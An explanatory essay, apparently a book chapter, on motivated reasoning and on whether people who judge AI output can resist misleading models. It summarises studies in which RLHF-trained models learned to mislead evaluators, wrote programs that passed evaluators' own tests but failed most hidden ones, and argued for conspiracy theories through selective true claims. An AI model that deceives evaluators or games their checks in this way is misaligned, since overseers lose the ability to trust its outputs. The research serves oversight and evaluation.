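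The 1989 experiment also did not vary when people learned they would be accountable. Everyone who had to face another person knew it before taking a position, and the experiment varied only whether they did their thinking before or after committing to that position. The evidence that a late warning of accountability is useless comes mainly from Tetlock's other work, including the experiment Kunda described.

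### People who are committed before they start

It is hard to say when someone commits to a position, because many people arrive with one. Danish researchers studied this with 889 city councillors and 2,109 members of the public. Participants read a table about two providers of elderly care, one municipal and one private, and had to work out which had the higher share of satisfied users. Denmark's parties disagree about private provision, so each answer was welcome to some participants and unwelcome to others. Before seeing the table, some participants were told they would have to justify their answer to someone who thought the other provider was better.

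The table shows the estimated chance of a right answer for people who would most dislike it and people who would most like it.

| | Least welcome answer | Most welcome answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, no justification | 32% | 83% | 51 points |
| Public, with justification | 47% | 81% | 34 points |
| Councillors, no justification | 57% | 92% | 35 points |
| Councillors, with justification | 44% | 98% | 54 points |

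Having to justify their answers seems to have made ordinary people fairer, although the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.09). It clearly made councillors more partisan. Councillors were better than the public at reading unwelcome figures when neither group had to give reasons, but this advantage disappeared when both did.

The demand for reasons made both councillors and the public put in more effort, but it had opposite effects on the partisan gap in the two groups. In a separate experiment that compared schools, the researchers measured how long people kept the information open on their screens. The demand raised the average from 24.3 to 29.3 seconds among councillors and from 14.4 to 16.5 seconds among the public.

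Councillors may have responded differently because voters punish politicians who change their minds. In line with this, the demand for reasons had no effect on councillors elected the year before, but widened the gap among those in office for at least five years. When the figures were unwelcome, experienced councillors more often justified their answers by citing special local circumstances. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and long-serving councillors may differ from new ones in other ways. But interest in politics alone doesn't explain the result, because among the public, the most politically interested people were the ones who became fairer.

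A warning that comes before the evidence may therefore still come too late if the fact-checker has publicly opposed the police cut, or if her colleagues know her as someone who never withdraws a verdict. She is then in much the same position as an experienced councillor. An editor could avoid some of this by giving the claim to someone who has not written about the police, and by withholding his opinion until that person has reported.

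### Amount, direction and timing

The best-established finding is that extra time makes people modestly more accurate. Separate teams have found this with headlines and tables in two countries, but none of their experiments found that time narrowed the partisan gap. Redirecting people's thinking is more promising, but the evidence for it is much weaker. It depends heavily on a few experiments with students, including the one from 1984 and Ballarini and Sloman's, in which the less numerate half became less accurate. Payment and redrawn data have had larger tests, but one team ran most of the tests of each.

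The clearest experiment on timing is from 1989, and it measured only how complex people's thoughts were. The Danish results make it more credible that commitment matters, because they come from a large sample of working politicians and a task with a right answer. They also make it hard to defend any simple rule that more thought is better or worse.

Nobody had deliberately misled the people in these experiments before they began. Considering the opposite seems best for the fact-checker, because it would make her reexamine the chart, while a request for reasons might make her return to her theory of policing. But that is an inference from how people treat evidence they like. To test it, researchers would have to mislead people with a chart, wait for their verdicts, and then compare those given more time with those told to imagine the opposite result.

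## Whether reflection protects people who judge AI output

Many of the false headlines in these experiments were implausible, so readers who stopped to ask whether the story was likely could often tell it was false. People who judge AI output face different material, because developers train AI systems partly on human approval. That training favors whatever wins approval, including bad reasons that a careful reader accepts.

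Suppose the fact-checker shows the burglary chart to an AI assistant. The assistant replies that the claim is true and adds two paragraphs about police numbers, response times and a similar rise in another city. She now has much more to think about, and all of it supports the wrong verdict.

### Models trained to win approval

Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. If the raters tend to miss a certain kind of mistake, the training does little to discourage it.

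In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes the evaluators' job harder. They used small models that are now well out of date. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

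Evaluators approved the models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often after the models were trained, but the models had hardly improved at the tasks. The table shows how often evaluators reached the wrong verdict and how often they approved output that was wrong.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before training | Wrong verdicts, after training | Wrong output approved, before | Wrong output approved, after |
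|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general user preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators would have done better after training by tossing a coin.

Laziness doesn't explain this. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

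Before training, a model's case for a wrong answer was often inconsistent. One argument began by defending the first answer and ended by defending the second. After training, the model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented or selectively quoted evidence was more convincing. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs now often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58 per cent of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

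The result for programs is less surprising than it looks. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. Training then made the model good at passing the one check that evaluators usually made. The results for questions are stronger evidence, because there the reward came from models of human judgment and nobody had built in a particular weakness.

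The experiment didn't vary the time limits, so it can't show whether longer thought would have helped. It probably would have if evaluators had spent the time on the passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words and parts of words), far more than most people can read in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. The people who established the right answers had no time limit. But an evaluator who spent an extra ten minutes on the argument alone would mostly have been studying text that training had made more persuasive.

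Training models on unhurried judgments doesn't seem to be enough either. The reward in the table's first row came from a model that imitated people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit, and evaluators still became much worse at catching mistakes. The imitation may have been poor, so this doesn't prove the original judgments were at fault. When the researchers instead rewarded a model for being right, it misled evaluators far less often on the items it got wrong.

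### Wrong labels and wrong explanations

An AI system's verdict can influence people even without an explanation. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of the verdict from the effect of the explanation. In the news part of the experiment, 589 Americans each rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then change their rating. About half the feedback was wrong. Some participants saw only a verdict of true or false, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model.

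In one false headline, Planned Parenthood, an American abortion provider, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". According to the misleading explanation, the headline was true because the organisation had announced a national bus tour to publicise its "Abortion Without Apology" campaign.

A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a wrong explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points, and a wrong explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Misleading explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. People's first ratings already leaned towards the truth, which left honest feedback less room to change them and may explain the difference.

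The experiment found no evidence that high CRT scorers were better protected from wrong feedback. For false headlines, the estimated effect of CRT score on people's response to it was −0.09 with an explanation and 0.13 without one, and neither was distinguishable from zero. In many other studies, by contrast, high scorers were better at judging headlines on their own. Danry and colleagues suggest that people may defer to a system presented as a fact-checker, or that high scorers already had little room to improve. People who said they knew more about a headline's subject believed false headlines slightly more after reading a misleading explanation (0.18, p = 0.02). Since people rated their own knowledge, these ratings may measure overconfidence.

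The logic of the explanation did matter. Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if the headline would have to be true (or false, depending on the label) whenever the explanation was true. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the misleading explanation was invalid than when it was valid (p = 0.02), which is about as much as explanations had added to belief on average. For true headlines, the difference was too uncertain to interpret. The researchers recommend teaching people to spot bad logic.

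Reflection would help with some errors. A reader can notice without any research that a bus tour doesn't amount to an "Abort-a-Palooza". But a valid argument from a false premise will pass the same check. The burglary chart is close to this, because if its bars represented the numbers fairly, burglaries would have doubled. The training that Wen and colleagues studied made the models' arguments more consistent and their fallacies less obvious. It seems to have removed some faults that a reader can find by thinking, but left the false evidence, which she can find only by checking it against another source.

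The experiment used short explanations from an old model, after the researchers had filtered out the poor ones. The materials for a second group, who judged trivia, also contain mistakes. One printed example treats "a plane's black box is black" as true, but flight recorders are orange, so the explanation labelled deceptive was correct. The results above come only from the headlines.

### Taking the machine's answer

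Unlike headlines, which are hard to check without outside information, CRT problems contain everything needed to solve them, so anyone given a wrong answer can find the mistake by working through the problem. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven such problems with ChatGPT available on the same screen. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Participants could ignore ChatGPT.

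In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without access to the AI system got 45.8 per cent of the problems right. Those with access got 71.0 per cent right when it was accurate and 31.5 per cent when it was not. They consulted it on about half the problems, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they used that answer four times out of five.

Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". The four-in-five figure overstates it, because the system's wrong answer was always the one people tend to think of first, and over half the answers from people without the system were wrong too. Someone who already believed the ball cost 10 cents wasn't adopting ChatGPT's answer when it agreed with her. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure, because the researchers assigned access at random.

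Access to the system also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, and their confidence didn't reliably fall when the system gave them more wrong answers. People reconsider when something makes them suspect a mistake, and a fluent explanation seems to make them less suspicious.

Two further experiments varied how much time or reason people had to think. In one, some participants had 30 seconds per problem and others had no time limit. In the other, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after each problem whether they were right. The table shows the share of right answers. The last two columns cover only people who consulted the AI system at least twice.

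| Condition | No AI available | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-second limit | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| No time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

Removing the time limit multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.8, both for people working alone and for regular users who received a wrong answer from the AI system. But the regular users had done so poorly under the limit that, even with unlimited time, they did worse than people who worked alone in a hurry. Some of that difference comes from the people themselves, since regular users trusted AI more and enjoyed thinking less than those who mostly ignored it.

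Payment and feedback had a larger effect, raising the rate at which people rejected a wrong answer after consulting the system from 20 to 42 per cent. Shaw and Nave always varied the two together, so their results don't show which of them mattered.

 The feedback may have done most of the work, because it showed people that the system was often wrong. Evaluators rarely get such feedback.

People who did better on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to adopt wrong answers. People who enjoy thinking were also less likely to do so, but the difference was smaller. This doesn't necessarily conflict with what Danry and colleagues found. Someone who can solve the bat-and-ball problem can see that 10 cents is wrong, whoever suggests it, but she can't use that skill to work out what Planned Parenthood announced.

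### Answering before seeing the advice

If people stop thinking once they have the system's answer, an obvious remedy is to make them think before they see it. Designers call such features cognitive forcing functions. For example, users may have to enter their own answer before they can see the system's.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), such features reduced people's reliance on wrong AI recommendations more than explanations did. But people tended to like and trust a design less the better they performed with it. The features mainly helped people who already enjoy thinking. If an editor introduced them, the staff who needed the least help might therefore improve the most, and the others might complain.

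Bad advice can still sway people who answer first. Everyone in the experiment by Danry and colleagues rated each headline before seeing the feedback, and misleading explanations still changed their ratings. The experiment had no group that saw the feedback first, so it can't rule out that rating first reduced the effect.

The value of a first answer also depends on the information behind it. The fact-checker can read the chart's axis, write down "5 per cent" and compare that figure with the assistant's reply. But if she only glances at the bars and writes down "doubled", the assistant will confirm her mistake, and she may now feel committed to it.

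The style of the reply may matter too. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. Giving people a way to verify the information made them more skeptical. A verification tool has an advantage over a request to think harder because it directs people to evidence the chatbot didn't supply.

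### Conversations that lower false beliefs

AI systems can also supply the evidence that a misled person lacks. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked about 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. Some then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to argue against it and answer the person's evidence. The others talked to the same model about something unrelated. The conversations averaged 8.4 minutes, a little less than the fact-checker's ten.

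On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the comparison group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27 per cent of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and two months and found no sign that the belief had returned.

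These figures come from the original paper, which has since needed correcting. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the journal issued an expression of concern after the researchers found inconsistencies in their data. According to a summary by Phelan for the journal's publisher, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and an error in merging code added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses. They still report a drop of about 20 per cent that lasted two months.

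The result is some evidence against the idea that people mainly use their reasoning to protect beliefs they want to hold. Many participants changed their minds even though they had first written down their reasons, which can entrench a judgment. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tried the method with 1,802 Republicans who thought there had been fraud in the 2020 election, a belief closely tied to party. Talking to the AI system reduced their confidence in the claim more than did an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Confidence fell most among the firmest believers, though theirs also had the furthest to fall.

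It is less clear that the conversations worked by making people deliberate. The original experiments had no group who spent eight minutes thinking about their conspiracy theory without the AI system's evidence. People in such a group might have reasoned their way to a stronger belief in the theory.

### Engagement or evidence

A later study, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to separating the two. It recruited 472 people with conspiratorial views about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and 1,042 with conspiratorial views about the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within days of each event, some participants discussed their theory with an AI system that argued against it, some read a list of the known facts, and some had an unrelated conversation.

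The discussion lowered belief by about 7 points compared with the unrelated conversation in both experiments. Compared with the list of facts, it lowered belief by 5.6 points more in the first experiment and 6.5 more in the second, so reading the list had lowered belief by only about one point. Engaging with a person's own theory therefore seems to lower belief much more than presenting the facts alone.

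But the discussion also contained arguments that the list did not. So little was known about Trump's attacker that the model relied less on evidence and reasoning than it had with older conspiracy theories. It more often asked open questions, recommended credible sources and urged people not to draw conclusions yet. The researchers counted these tactics but didn't vary them, so we can't tell which of them, if any, made the difference.

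Other experiments varied the conversation itself. *Just the facts* describes one that compared eight versions among 1,297 people, and the effect survived most of the changes. Costello, Rabb and colleagues conclude from such work that the conversations work mainly because they present relevant facts and evidence. Who presents them doesn't seem to matter much. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a study of 955 people, the conversations still worked when participants thought the AI system was a human.

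There is only weak evidence that people become more careful thinkers in general. Two months after the first assassination attempt on Trump, a gunman was found on his property. People who had discussed the first attempt with the AI system had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about the second, compared with the others. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked about an attack on a church in Michigan, and the earlier discussion had made no detectable difference. People who had had that discussion did believe slightly less in conspiracies in general, by about 3 points.

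### The same conversation in reverse

If engagement by itself protected people, it should also protect them from an AI system that argues for a falsehood. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers instructed an AI system to argue either for or against it. A fact-checking program rated about nine in ten of these theories false.

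The table shows how many points out of 100 people's belief moved in the direction the system argued.

| AI system | Arguing for the conspiracy | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

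Except in the third row, the systems were about as good at misleading people as at informing them, though some models were better at misleading and others at informing. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was an exception because it mostly argued against the conspiracy it was instructed to promote, so belief fell by 14 points.

In the first two experiments, people also rated the system's arguments as stronger when it promoted the conspiracy, and said it gave them more new information. Across all four experiments, ratings leaned slightly the other way once the researchers excluded conversations in which the system hadn't followed its instructions. Either way, people's opinion of the arguments gave them little warning.

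The truth had one advantage, which was that it more often produced large changes. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against the conspiracy theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Misleading conversations more often produced small changes, perhaps because they persuaded people that there might be some truth in the theory.

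So the content people engage with matters more than whether they engage. Even accurate evidence isn't always safe, as the third row of the table shows. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it became about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracies. Part of that drop came from the 15 per cent of conversations in which it didn't argue for the conspiracy at all. In the rest, it kept 64 per cent of the standard model's effect. It did this by paltering, which means choosing suggestive facts, leaving out context and placing true claims side by side to imply a false conclusion.

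The burglary chart misleads in the same way. Burglaries did rise, and every number on the chart is correct, so a fact-checker who verified only the numbers would pass it.

People were quite willing to give up what the AI system had led them to believe. After the misleading conversations, the researchers told participants about the deception, and a second conversation rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, ending about 6 points below its level before the misleading conversations. The students who read about firefighters in 1980 had held on to much more of what they were told, especially if they had written an explanation. But those students had only learned that the cases were invented, while these participants heard specific arguments against the conspiracy. The researchers measured belief immediately after the rebuttal, so some of it may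 have returned later.

People's willingness to speak publicly moved much less towards falsehood than their beliefs did. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The share willing to post in favor of the conspiracy fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it, but rose by less than 9 points with any of the models after they heard the case for it. People may be more careful when their reputation is at stake, which would be reassuring about evaluators who publish their verdicts. But these were mock posts, and a person who won't repeat a claim in public may still act on it.

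### Hearing both sides

A manipulated evaluator needs the case against her verdict, but she may not be able to think of it herself. In AI debate, which Irving and Askell discuss as a way to train AI systems, two models argue for opposing answers and a human judges between them. This resembles considering the opposite, except that a model supplies the opposing case. If one model told the fact-checker that burglaries had doubled, the other would have a reason to point to the axis.

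The experiments on conspiracy theories give some reason for hope, because people who heard the false case first and the rebuttal second ended up closer to the truth. But the researchers had also told them which side was lying, which a judge in a debate wouldn't know. A debate could also fail if one side found a persuasive falsehood that the other couldn't refute in terms the judge understood. Wen and colleagues list several methods for helping evaluators, including debate, written critiques and automatically generated tests. They noted in 2024 that most research on these methods hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here.

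### Models as judges

Developers increasingly use models to judge the output of other models. A model has no friends to lose by reaching an unwelcome verdict, so it may be safe from the pressures that Kahan describes. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) partly supports this. It repeated four earlier studies of political motivated reasoning with ten models from five families, and the models did not reproduce the human pattern when they answered as themselves. However, how the information was presented affected how often some models declined to give an opinion, which could distort a judge's results in another way.

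A model may behave differently when a developer tells it to answer as a particular kind of person. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), researchers gave models such personas and tested them on the same reasoning problems. Scores were about a third lower on average when the persona was a physically disabled person than when it was an able-bodied one. Those models are old, and a drop in accuracy isn't the same as political bias. Still, a developer who gives a model judge a persona can't assume that only its tone will change. Experiments on people also can't settle whether a model judge becomes less biased when it reasons longer before giving its verdict.

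A model judge with no political party can still have the other weaknesses of the people it learned from. For example, the reward models in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had learned to predict human approval, and the models trained to score well with them also became better at misleading people.

Some researchers hope to avoid relying on a model's arguments by looking for signs of deception in its internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried one such detector. It recognised faulty programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the models that had become misleading through ordinary training.
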